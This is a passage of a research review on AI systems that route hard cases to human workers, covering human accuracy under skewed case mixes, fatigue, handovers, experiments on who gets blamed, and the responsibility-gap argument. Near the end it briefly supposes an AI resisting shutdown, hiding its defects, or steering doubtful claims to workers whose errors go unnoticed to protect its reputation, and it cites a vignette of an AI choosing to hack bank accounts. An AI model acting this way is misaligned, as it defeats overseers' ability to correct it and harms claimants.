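The rise from 15 to 21 percent is invented. *Too Much of the Same* provides the most direct evidence that routing can change how well people decide. It tested three deferral methods and then ran an experiment on people.

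Routers tend to defer cases that are difficult for the machine, and these tend to come from categories with few examples in its training data. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer of two diagnoses made up about 3 percent of the training images. When the three methods deferred 10 percent of all cases, they deferred between 38 and 48 percent of those with the rarer diagnosis. The researchers also made one category of galaxy photographs scarce in the training data, and most of the images deferred to people then came from that category. Its share of deferred images rose from about half to about 90 percent under two of the methods, and to 67 percent under the third.

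The researchers recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who left the browser tab at most once. Each person classified 150 photographs of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, which gave 33,900 answers. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, another saw 90 percent smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90 percent non-smooth ones. All the images came from the same two pools. The participants knew that an AI had passed these images on because a human seemed the safer choice, but they did not know the proportions, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

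People did worse on whichever kind they saw most. The two figures marked "about" follow by arithmetic from the others.

| Group | Smooth galaxies right | Non-smooth galaxies right | All images right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| Mostly smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Mostly non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

For a smooth galaxy, the odds of a right answer were 2.19 times as high in the equal group as in the mostly smooth group. For a non-smooth galaxy, they were 1.89 times as high in the equal group as in the mostly non-smooth group. Both differences were statistically significant.

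The study's test showed no significant overall difference between the groups (p = 0.735), even though accuracy was about ten percentage points lower in the skewed groups. This is because the test gives equal weight to smooth and non-smooth galaxies. The group shown mostly smooth galaxies became less accurate on smooth ones and more accurate on non-smooth ones, and these changes roughly cancel out in the test. But 90 percent of that group's images were smooth, so it lost many more correct answers than it gained.

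The shortfall in accuracy can be split the same way as X's error rate. If the mostly smooth group had matched the equal group's accuracy on each kind of galaxy, it would have got about 73 percent right, but it got 65 percent. The mostly non-smooth group would have got about 77 percent right, but it got 66 percent. So nearly all of the shortfall came from people judging the same kind of image less accurately, rather than from the case mix.

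*Too Much of the Same* suggests an explanation called the test-taker's effect, in which a student who has answered "C" four times in a row starts to doubt a fifth "C" even when it's right. The answers fit this to some extent, since people shown mostly smooth images called roughly 43 percent of them non-smooth when only 10 percent were. In the skewed groups, people who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were also more often wrong the longer the run had been. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a set that is 90 percent smooth, a long run is usually a run of "smooth", and switching to "non-smooth" will usually be a mistake whatever the person's reasons. The researchers call this part of the work exploratory.

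Participants did better on the rare kind of galaxy, which is nearly the opposite of what earlier research found. Airport screeners and readers of mammograms miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Because the machine can approve claims but not deny them, a disproportionate share of the claimants who reach X and Y will be ineligible. Caseworkers who behaved like the galaxy participants would begin to award claims they should deny, and the agency would lose money. If they instead behaved like the airport screeners, they would occasionally deny an eligible claimant, and someone like the man with the back injury would lose his benefits.

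The experiment was a ten-minute task for untrained people, which is very different from work in a benefits office. The researchers had removed unclear photographs, so the images were easier than the cases a real router leaves for people. Experienced caseworkers may also have a good idea of how many claims of each kind to expect. The experiment skewed the mix of right answers, not the difficulty, so it doesn't test a run of very hard claims. Still, it makes it hard to defend treating accuracy as a fixed property of the handler, as most routers do.

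### Tired handlers

Fatigue is a more obvious reason why a run of very hard claims would hurt X's work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. It also uses a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 films in a row. Accuracy can decline in trivial work too. Mou and colleagues found nine people whose accuracy at labelling everyday photographs dropped by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session.

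Zhang and colleagues built a router that takes this into account. It keeps a count, $\rho$, of the cases it has sent to the person so far in the session. Each deferred case adds one to the count, and cases the machine keeps add nothing. The person's chance of being right, $w(\rho)$, first rises as they warm up and then falls:

$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\rho_1}\right)^2 & \text{up to } \rho_1 \text{ cases} \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_2)}} & \text{after that} \end{cases}$$

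Here $w_0$, $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ are the person's accuracy when fresh, at their best and when exhausted. The peak comes after $\rho_1$ cases, the decline is steepest at $\rho_2$, and $k$ sets how sudden the decline is. With one of the paper's sets of values and a session of 100 cases, a person's accuracy starts at 80 percent, rises to about 95 percent after two or three cases, falls to about 73 percent by the fiftieth and ends close to 50 percent. The router learns by trial and error when to defer to the person, within upper and lower limits on the person's workload. It might send a hard case to the person when they are fresh but leave an equally hard one with the machine late in the day, when the person is tired.

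On four sets of images, this router beat the best competing method by 0.9 to 3 points on a measure that averages accuracy over different amounts of deferral. With people who tired very quickly, its advantage on one of the sets was 5 points. All the human performance was simulated, even in the test based on real radiologists, which used simulated people whose accuracy followed the 1997 curve. The results show that a router can make good use of a fatigue curve that is roughly right, but nobody has yet shown this with actual tired staff.

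The count also ignores difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, X's thousand very hard claims would be as tiring as Y's thousand moderate ones. A router of this kind could protect X from too many claims, but it would not predict the 60 extra errors if the difficulty of the claims wore X out.

Mou and colleagues instead let the router learn from whether the person's recent decisions were right. Most of their tests also use simulated people, but they replayed real answers from three of the photograph labellers. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points compared with an ordinary router, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A benefits office could rarely supply that feedback in time. In the simulations, its absence mattered little when people tired in the usual pattern, but more when they didn't. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could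 use these records to monitor individual workers. The system meant to prevent X's tired mistakes would then also keep a record of them.

People under pressure also start taking shortcuts. Glaze and colleagues report that staff who decide disability claims at the US Social Security Administration develop rules of thumb because they have many cases and need to work fast. The agency's appeals office found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. The errors probably came from shortcuts that skip some required steps but usually still lead to the right result.

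A router could make such shortcuts more dangerous, though Glaze and colleagues don't study this. X assumed that a gap in an employment record meant the man had left work by choice. That assumption may have been right for most claims when X handled a mix of ordinary and unusual ones. Once a machine takes the ordinary claims, a larger share of the rest are unusual, so X's assumption will be wrong more often even though X hasn't changed.

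### Late handovers and missing information

Sometimes an AI has already started work on a case before a person receives it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers, chosen at random, supervised an AI system that handled certain standard chats, and they remained responsible for finishing those chats. Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker when the AI couldn't handle the problem or the customer was getting frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own.

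The researchers compared these chats with similar ones that a person had handled from the start. Chats handed over because the problem was too difficult took 19 percent longer, but customers' ratings and repeat contacts were about the same. Chats handed over because the customer was frustrated took 41 percent longer, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to get in touch again about the same problem. When workers took over on their own initiative, chats took only about 10 percent longer and repeat contacts seemed slightly less common, but ratings were 0.52 points lower.

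The handovers for frustration mostly came late in the chat. Workers then replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions, which Wang and colleagues interpret as giving up on conversations that already seemed lost. A supervisor reading only the worker's half of the transcript would see someone slow and unhelpful. But some of those customers might have been hard to please whoever answered them, and the experiment can't rule this out because it randomised which workers had the AI, not which customers became frustrated. The timing of the handover probably matters, but by how much is uncertain.

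In the same experiment, workers with access to the AI were slightly faster on chats that didn't involve it, and their ratings on those chats were 0.09 points higher, apparently because they had more attention to spare. The same could happen at the benefits office. If X and Y did better on hard claims once the simple ones were gone, the office's total in the second row of the table would be below 380.

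A handover can also leave out information that the handler needs, such as an older file or, in the galaxy experiment, the proportions of the two kinds. But adding information doesn't always help. *Too Much of the Same* cites an experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022) in which showing people the machine's prediction moved their answers towards it. If X had seen the router's estimate of a 40 percent chance that the man was not eligible, X might have been more likely to deny the claim.

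### Skills that fade

People may also lose skills when a machine does most of the work. The pilots of Flight 447 had flown little by hand before they suddenly had to. Wang and colleagues name skill erosion as a risk for staff who only supervise AI and take over when it fails, but they did not measure it, and 17 days would have been too short to see much. The idea is plausible for routed cases but largely untested.

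Practice could also have the opposite effect, and X might become very good at very hard claims after a year of handling nothing else. *Too Much of the Same* mentions a 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues in which people who worked on deferred cases felt more capable and more satisfied than people who got a random selection, though people can feel more capable without being more accurate.

The bigger risk may be to Y, who no longer sees any very hard claims. When X is ill, those claims will go to Y, who was already worse at them and is now out of practice. The machine may be no better as a substitute. Alves and colleagues point out that some methods train the machine and the router together and don't penalise the machine for errors on cases it will pass on. A machine trained this way is weakest on the cases it would have to take back in a staff shortage.

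The office also stops learning how well anyone but X would decide very hard claims. Its estimate that Y gets 30 percent of them wrong dates from when Y still decided some. After a few years of sending them all to X, the manager will see an error rate of 21 percent and have no recent figure to compare it with.

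## Whom people blame after a machine hands over a case

Caseworkers are blamed for their errors only when somebody judges them, whether that is a manager, a claimant, a court or the caseworkers themselves. Researchers have run experiments on how people assign blame when a machine played a part in what went wrong. The experiments use stories about cars, bail hearings, bank loans and drones, but none about systems that route cases, so applying the results to routed cases takes some guesswork. Most of the experiments find that people lean towards blaming the human. Several find the opposite, and much of the disagreement seems to come from what the human had done.

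### A car crash and a bail decision

Avery had thirty Americans eligible for jury service each read sixteen reports of accidents in a car that mostly drives itself but tells the driver to take over when it meets something it can't manage. The reports differed in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was, and how long the driver had been in control before the crash. After each report, participants rated who was at fault on a slider from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), with 50 meaning equal fault.

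The average was 12.5, and no single report averaged as high as 28, even when an out-of-practice driver took over in a difficult situation and crashed soon afterwards. Avery then relabelled the AI's end of the slider for two more groups of thirty. The average was again 12.5 when the label was the AI's developers, and 15.4 when it was the company that created the AI. So people didn't avoid blaming the AI in order to blame its makers.

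Another 35 people read one report each and answered separate questions about fault, cause, blame and legal liability. Their answers hardly differed from one question to the next. A modest difference could easily go undetected in a group that small, but the result suggests that jurors may not distinguish blame from liability as lawyers would like.

People clearly blamed the driver, but the car study had no comparison with a driver who took over from a human.

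In Avery's bail study, 130 people read about an adviser with an excellent record. Half read that the adviser was an AI, and half that it was a human expert. The adviser recommended bail of $40,000 for a young Black man charged with assault, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The judge had to review every case and was not allowed to decide on the recommendation alone, but set bail at $40,000 anyway. The man couldn't pay and spent a significant amount of time in jail on charges that came to nothing. Auditors later concluded that racial bias might explain the decision.

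On a slider where 0 meant the judge was definitely at fault, the average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was human. The second figure was not reliably different from an even split. Avery calls this tendency to blame the person who takes over from a machine "fumble bias" and attributes it to perceived moral capacity. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to find more fault with whoever they rated higher. If people don't think a machine can do moral wrong, the human is the only suitable target for blame.

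The nine-point gap is statistically significant but modest, and it comes from one experiment. Because the slider only records shares, people who move it towards the judge may be angrier with the judge or just more willing to excuse the AI, and only the anger would make the judge worse off.

The AI in the bail study also gave bad advice, whereas a router that defers a claim gives no advice. People would have less reason to fault the benefits office's router for choosing X than they had to fault the bail adviser, so X's share of the blame might be even larger than the judge's. Or people might not think the router took part at all, and would then judge X as they would any caseworker who made a mistake.

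Avery also tried to correct the bias. Eighty people read the version with the AI adviser, and half also read about research showing that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. The average was 38.3 without this information and 49.4 with it, almost an even split. But the informed participants were told plainly that handovers set people up to fail, so they may simply have given the answer this suggested. Their answers also varied more, with a standard deviation of about 28 points against 18. Avery suggests that some of them may have blamed the judge more after learning that people in the judge's position tend to do badly.

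### An AI as a teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation then found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story indicated which of the two had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a 100-point scale, with higher numbers assigning more to the employee. In some versions, they imagined being that employee.

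| Experiment | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Someone else's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601 people) | Someone else's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

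The paper gives two values for one average, 64.59 and 65.59. This report uses the lower one, which fits the paper's other results better. With the higher one, the largest gap would be 14 points. The gap was about the same whether the harm was serious (falsifying clients' finances and lending them more than they could repay) or minor (a filing error that made another team work overtime).

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the gap by perceived autonomy, or how free each teammate seems to choose what to do. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so the human looks like the one who could have acted differently. In the second experiment, participants rated the employee's relative autonomy at about 71 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and about 53 when it was a person. In the statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 5.3 points of the overall 12.2-point effect, which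 is less than half. Even that share is uncertain, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, and some may have chosen a rating that justified the answer they had just given.

The experiments also tested whether people take on responsibility because an AI threatens their sense of worth, and found no sign of it. How much of a mind people saw in the teammate made no difference either. This casts some doubt on Avery's explanation, since one of the questions about the teammate's mind was whether it could tell right from wrong. Avery's correlation between moral capacity and fault combines ratings of judges, experts and AIs, so it may exist only because the AI was rated low on both.

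None of the four experiments was preregistered, so the researchers had not publicly committed to their predictions and analyses beforehand and had more room to choose the analysis that looked best. Still, the effect appeared in every experiment, and only the first result was close to the usual threshold for significance. A bigger limitation is that all the stories were about bank lending and left open who had made the mistake. When X denies a claim, people know who denied it but may well not know whether the cause was carelessness, the workload or a missing file. It would be interesting to know whether they also assume the human was at fault when the cause is unclear.

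### Blaming oneself

When other people blame a caseworker, the result can be retraining or a lawsuit. Caseworkers who blame themselves can become distressed or fail to contest a mark against them that they don't deserve.

The fourth experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues directly compared how people judge themselves with how they judge others. Participants who imagined being the employee took 8 to 10 points less responsibility than other participants gave an employee called Jo, whether the teammate was an AI or a colleague. Having an AI teammate raised the employee's responsibility by about the same amount in both groups. The participants only imagined the mistake, however, and real employees facing discipline might defend themselves harder.

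*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 274 people oversaw an autonomous delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time, the drone got into trouble and handed control to the participant, who saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out any actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. In the last video, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

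People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and knew less about what was going on. They still had a choice, because they could reject the action, but they seldom did. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the AI's developer. The paper is inconsistent about how responsible they held the AI itself. Its abstract reports no change, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

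The greyed-out buttons improved safety only when a single action remained. People in that group made better decisions than those with two, four or six actions, who all did equally well. But the people with a single action were also the ones who stopped feeling responsible for the result.

A caseworker with a deferred claim is more like a drone participant with all six actions available, because the router doesn't rule out any answer. If the drone result carries over, the caseworker will feel fully responsible for a denial, even though the agency decided how many claims they had to clear and which papers came with them. But every drone participant worked under the same time limit, so the experiment can't show whether an impossible workload would have made them feel less responsible.

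An employer could also exploit this result to keep staff feeling responsible, by giving them two options, one of which is useless. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which they consider neither effective oversight nor a fair basis for holding someone responsible.

### Handing the work to a machine

In the experiments so far, the human either took over from a machine or worked beside one. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) found in *Hiding Behind Machines* that people can reduce the blame they get by handing work to a machine.

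In a laboratory experiment in Germany, 149 people first solved logic puzzles. Each person then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. For about half of them the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's earnings by up to 40 units, worth €4. They set an amount for each possible combination of choice and outcome before learning which had occurred.

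When the outcome was good, delegating made no significant difference to the reward. When it was bad, people in the machine group received an average of 8.53 units if they had relied on their own answers and 12.96 if they had delegated to the machine. The corresponding averages in the human group were 7.29 and 8.26, a difference that could be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame onto a machine but not onto another person.

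This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Only one of the two differences was statistically significant (p = 0.041), and the paper reports no direct test of whether they differ from each other. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests a gap that large between the groups would arise by chance about one time in five. The sums were also small, about 44 cents for delegating to the machine, and participants on average rewarded even the people whose choice turned out badly. Decision-makers didn't seem to expect any advantage, since they were not significantly more likely to delegate to the machine than to a person.

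Even if the effect is real, it doesn't contradict Avery. The delegator in the German experiment corresponds to the benefits agency, which gave a router the job of choosing caseworkers. X receives the handoff, like Avery's judge and driver. People might judge the agency more gently and X more harshly because a machine made the assignment. No experiment here included both positions, so this is a guess.

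### When people blame the machine more

Some observers do blame the machine more. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University on cars that, much like Avery's, require drivers to be ready to take control at any moment. People were still more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver.

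One possible reason is that such stories differ in who makes a visible mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about a pedestrian killed by a car that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less than the human. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which humans and machines acted independently. In their first two studies, people put more blame on whoever had broken a norm, whether it was a human or a machine.

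People sometimes blame someone for a mistake without asking whether it was avoidable. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that it is unreasonable to expect drivers to stay vigilant and take over at once when the automation fails, yet people hold them primarily responsible for the crash.

Blame also depends on how much the machine decides for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied the machine's autonomy, which Nyilasy and colleagues had only measured. Participants read about money stolen from hacked bank accounts and rated the blame of the human and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. When the human told the AI to hack the accounts, they gave the human 87 and the AI 47. When the human asked only for money and the AI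 chose to hack, they gave the AI 74 and the human 50. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

They then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who carried it out | Blame for the giver | Blame for the one who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking accounts | Human | AI | 87 | 47 |
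| Make money by hacking accounts | AI | Human | 57 | 87 |
| Make money | Human | AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money | AI | Human | 26 | 94 |

The last row is the closest any of these experiments comes to a routed case. An AI sets a task that is harmless in itself, a human decides how to do it, and it goes wrong. The AI got only 26 points of blame, about half of what a human got for giving the same instruction. But X made an honest mistake, while the human in this story committed a crime, and a thief would probably get little sympathy just because a machine set the task. The comparison also changed both roles at once. Without a version in which a human instructs another human, we can't separate the effect of an AI giving the task from the effect of a human carrying it out.

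X, the caseworker, has most of the features that attract blame in these studies. X made the visible mistake and chose how to read the file, while the router worked as its owner intended. X might therefore get much of the blame even if a human manager had assigned the claim. If the router has any effect of its own, it may mostly be on how much blame everyone else gets.

That share depends partly on what observers know. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people blamed the human user less when the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results, while the AI's blame stayed about the same. Avery found no such drop in blame for the driver when the slider named the developers or the company, but Avery's participants learned nothing about what those people had done wrong. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of hiring decisions, people likewise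 blamed an AI's developer and user more when its explanation showed that it discriminated by gender. If the same holds for routers, putting the agency's name on X's file would do little to reduce the blame on X, but stating that the agency had assigned forty claims that day might reduce it much more.

### If the machine can't be at fault

People who blame a machine may have to reassign that blame when a court or an employer needs a person or company to hold responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines where the machine's share goes. In a preregistered experiment, 199 mock jurors divided fault for accidental harms, such as an AI deleting a company's data, among the AI, its user, the organisation that deployed it and the victim. About 36 percent of those whose answers passed the checks gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.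 The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

Three jurors who began with identical answers show how differently people did this:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

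One juror gave the AI's whole share of fault to the deployer. Another divided it among the others in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's and user's combined share by more than the AI's share, leaving the deployer with less fault than before.

Of the 97 answers that had faulted the AI, 73 percent leaked some blame to the victim or the user, if the deployer ought to absorb all of it. If spreading the blame in proportion is acceptable, the figure is 27 percent. Some of this may be noise, because people change their minds and no comparison group answered twice without the new information. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that people who blame a router will go on to blame the agency. At the benefits office, they could blame X, or the man with the back injury for not having explained the gap in his employment record.

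### What workers say

Experiments with invented stories can't show what it is like to work under such a system. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management at their workplaces. They identify an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes even though some or all of the authority over those outcomes has moved to an AI.

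The asymmetry was clearest in finance, where software approved or refused loans and bank staff had to explain the result. One banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Staff often didn't know the reason themselves and had few ways to correct a decision that didn't account for something important, such as a bankruptcy caused by a natural disaster.

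X's position is different because X does decide the claim. Three interviewees worked with AI systems that allocated work or resources, and their accounts are closer to routing. Two were crew members at a chain whose system assigned them to stations, and the other was a supply chain analyst.

One crew member called the system "a new manager" and said that someone came in once a week to check that staff were following it. The other noticed that a colleague was always at the bar and suspected that the system assigned people by speed or skill, but had no way to find out. This worker also missed the contact with managers and colleagues that the system had replaced. People who ignored the system frustrated the analyst because they disrupted everyone else's work.

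Lee and colleagues found that people had to give little explanation for following the system but had to justify departing from it. This may affect blame in a way the experiments don't capture. X will have to account for going against the system if X passes back a difficult claim and the delay causes trouble, but for the mistake if X keeps the claim and gets it wrong.

These interviews are too few to show how common the problem is. The three workers talked mainly about unfair assignments, compliance and lost contact with colleagues, and did not describe taking the blame for a mistake on work the system had given them.

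### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have varied who chose a person for a job and then measured whom people blamed when it went wrong, though the psychology literature may contain one. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), which discusses AI systems that manage teams, warns that a failure could bring unjust blame on a human worker assigned a task. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) studies whether people and language models, playing managers, assign projects to a human or an AI when they know how accurate each is likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the work. Researchers could adapt this set-up to test blame by adding a failed project and asking a second group whom they blame.

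A simpler version could use the benefits office. Each participant would read one of three accounts in which X makes the same mistake with the same papers and wrongly denies a claim. X would have the file because the router chose X, because the team manager chose X by the same rule, or because X took the next file from a pile. Half the participants in each group would also learn that X had forty claims that day and that Y had a lower predicted chance of getting this one wrong.

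Participants should rate X, the manager, the agency, the vendor and the router on separate scales, so that excusing the router doesn't automatically mean blaming X. If they blamed X more when the router made the choice than when the manager did, Avery's fumble bias would extend to routing. If they blamed X equally in both versions but blamed the agency less when it used a router, the router would protect the agency without increasing the blame on X. If learning about the forty claims shifted blame from X to the manager but not from X to the agency behind the router, the problem would be that people don't see a workload limit in software as somebody's decision.

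The researchers would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Avery's bail study, and about 275 for one as small as that in the first experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues. Some participants should be caseworkers' supervisors, because it is their judgement that puts a mark on X's record, and none of the experiments on blame described here set out to recruit them.

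## The argument that nobody is responsible

Participants in the blame experiments nearly always blamed someone, but that doesn't show that anyone deserved it. Some philosophers argue that when a machine has learned its own behaviour, the harm it causes may be nobody's fault. If they are right about routers, blaming the benefits agency for a bad assignment could be as unfair as blaming X.

This argument is about the assignment, not the decision on the claim. X may be at fault for misreading the man's file even if nobody is at fault for sending it to X instead of Y.

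### Elevators and killer robots

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins with how people usually divide responsibility for machines. A manufacturer tells the buyer what a machine will do, and the buyer who then uses it takes over responsibility for the results. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division works only if somebody can predict what the machine will do.

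In one of Matthias's examples, which is close to a router, software decides which elevator goes where in a tall office building and keeps learning from the traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average. But the software has changed its own settings since it was installed, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for it. Better programming wouldn't remove such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

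A benefits router could learn in the same way. Suppose the office receives 1,000 difficult medical claims a year, and Y would get 15 percent of them wrong and X 30 percent. If the router sent them all to Y, it would have no data on whether X had improved, so it sends X 20 of them as a test. These happen to include the claim from the man with the back injury. On average, X gets six of the 20 wrong, compared with three if Y had handled them.

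In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, a machine that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. A commander who fires a long-range gun accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, but doesn't control a weapon that really chooses its own targets. The machine can't be responsible because nobody could punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the victims, for whose deaths nobody is responsible, or to the officer who gets the blame.

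For the man's claim, the argument would go like this:

1. X did not control the assignment.
2. The designers could not foresee that a policy learned from data would make this assignment.
3. The router is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible.
4. Nobody else meets the conditions for being responsible.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for the bad match between the claim and the caseworker.

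If X could have passed the claim back, the premise about X is less simple. The premise about the designers depends on whether they had to foresee this particular assignment or only assignments of this kind.

Sparrow's argument about weapons doesn't transfer well to routing. It is about machines that act on something like their own desires and values, and Sparrow accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon is like artillery. The benefits router minimizes a quantity that the agency chose, so by this standard it is like artillery too. The case for a responsibility gap in routing therefore has to rest on Matthias's argument, which requires only that nobody can predict or control what the machine will do.

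### Could the router be responsible?

Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if people can punish it, and that punishment requires it to suffer in a way that would move us. If we punished it and then found it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Penalising a router during training is not punishment in Sparrow's sense. Engineers use the word because a wrongful denial adds to the loss that training tries to reduce. If they penalised the router for an error it hadn't made, they would need to correct its training, but they would not have wronged it.

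Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, describes Floridi and Sanders' view that an AI system can't be responsible for wrongdoing but can be accountable for it, because people can modify or delete it. This stretches the word "accountable" too far. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that human operators act knowing that a bad decision may damage their own future. Software has no career or professional standing to lose, so changing it after a failure is engineering, and the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. The agency would still owe the man an explanation even if it retrained its router every night.

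A router built on a language model might give fluent reasons for choosing X. If accurate, those reasons could help an investigator, but the router would still have nothing at stake in giving them.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) doesn't rule out that future machines will feel pain, but it adds that this alone wouldn't make them responsible. DeBardeleben warns that a system with a stake in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. A router with a reputation to protect might, for example, send doubtful claims to caseworkers whose mistakes rarely come to light. The premise that the router is not a moral agent is true of present routers, and there are good reasons not to build one that is a moral agent.

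### Does it follow that nobody is responsible?

An argument by elimination needs a complete list of candidates. The list above leaves out the executives who bought the router, the official who allowed it to run tests on live claims, the manager who could move claims by hand, and the agency itself. Someone who thinks nobody is responsible can reply that none of them knew about this assignment either, but it isn't obvious that they needed to know about it to be responsible.

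Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander who doesn't control which targets a weapon attacks may still control the risk that it attacks the wrong ones. On this account, someone controls an outcome if they could give an order with which the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation, and without which it would occur in none. The agency can't control whether this man's claim is among the 20 test claims. But if it allows the tests, 20 claimants face twice the usual risk of error, and if it forbids them, nobody does. Matthias even writes that the creator of a learning system must "explicitly permit" its errors, and a person can be responsible for giving permission.

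Himmelreich limits this to cases in which the alternative wouldn't have carried the risk. The limit matters for routing because every way of assigning claims, including having a manager work from a list, sends some of them to the wrong caseworker. The agency controls the extra risk from the tests, but it can't eliminate bad matches.

Responsibility for a harm requires knowledge of the risk as well as control over it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure but is responsible because he or she knew about the danger before setting out. By the same reasoning, there may be a responsibility gap when the people who chose to use an AI system couldn't have foreseen the sort of harm it caused, but there is none when they foresaw it or should have.

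The argument also has trouble with Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. Under that definition, a gap exists only if nobody is responsible for what a machine did, and a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Suppose the team manager had given X a few medical claims to see how X was getting on, and one of them went wrong. Most people would probably find the manager's decision reasonable. If the manager wouldn't be to blame for the bad match, then there is no gap when a router makes the same match and nobody is to blame.

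A better candidate for a responsibility gap would be a router that sends X another hard claim at ten to five, when X has been making obvious mistakes since three. A manager in the room would have noticed the mistakes and would be at fault for ignoring them. If the agency and the vendor could not reasonably have foreseen that the router would do this, nobody is responsible. But everyone knows that people get tired, so it's hard to believe that they couldn't have foreseen it.

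### What defenders of the gap can say

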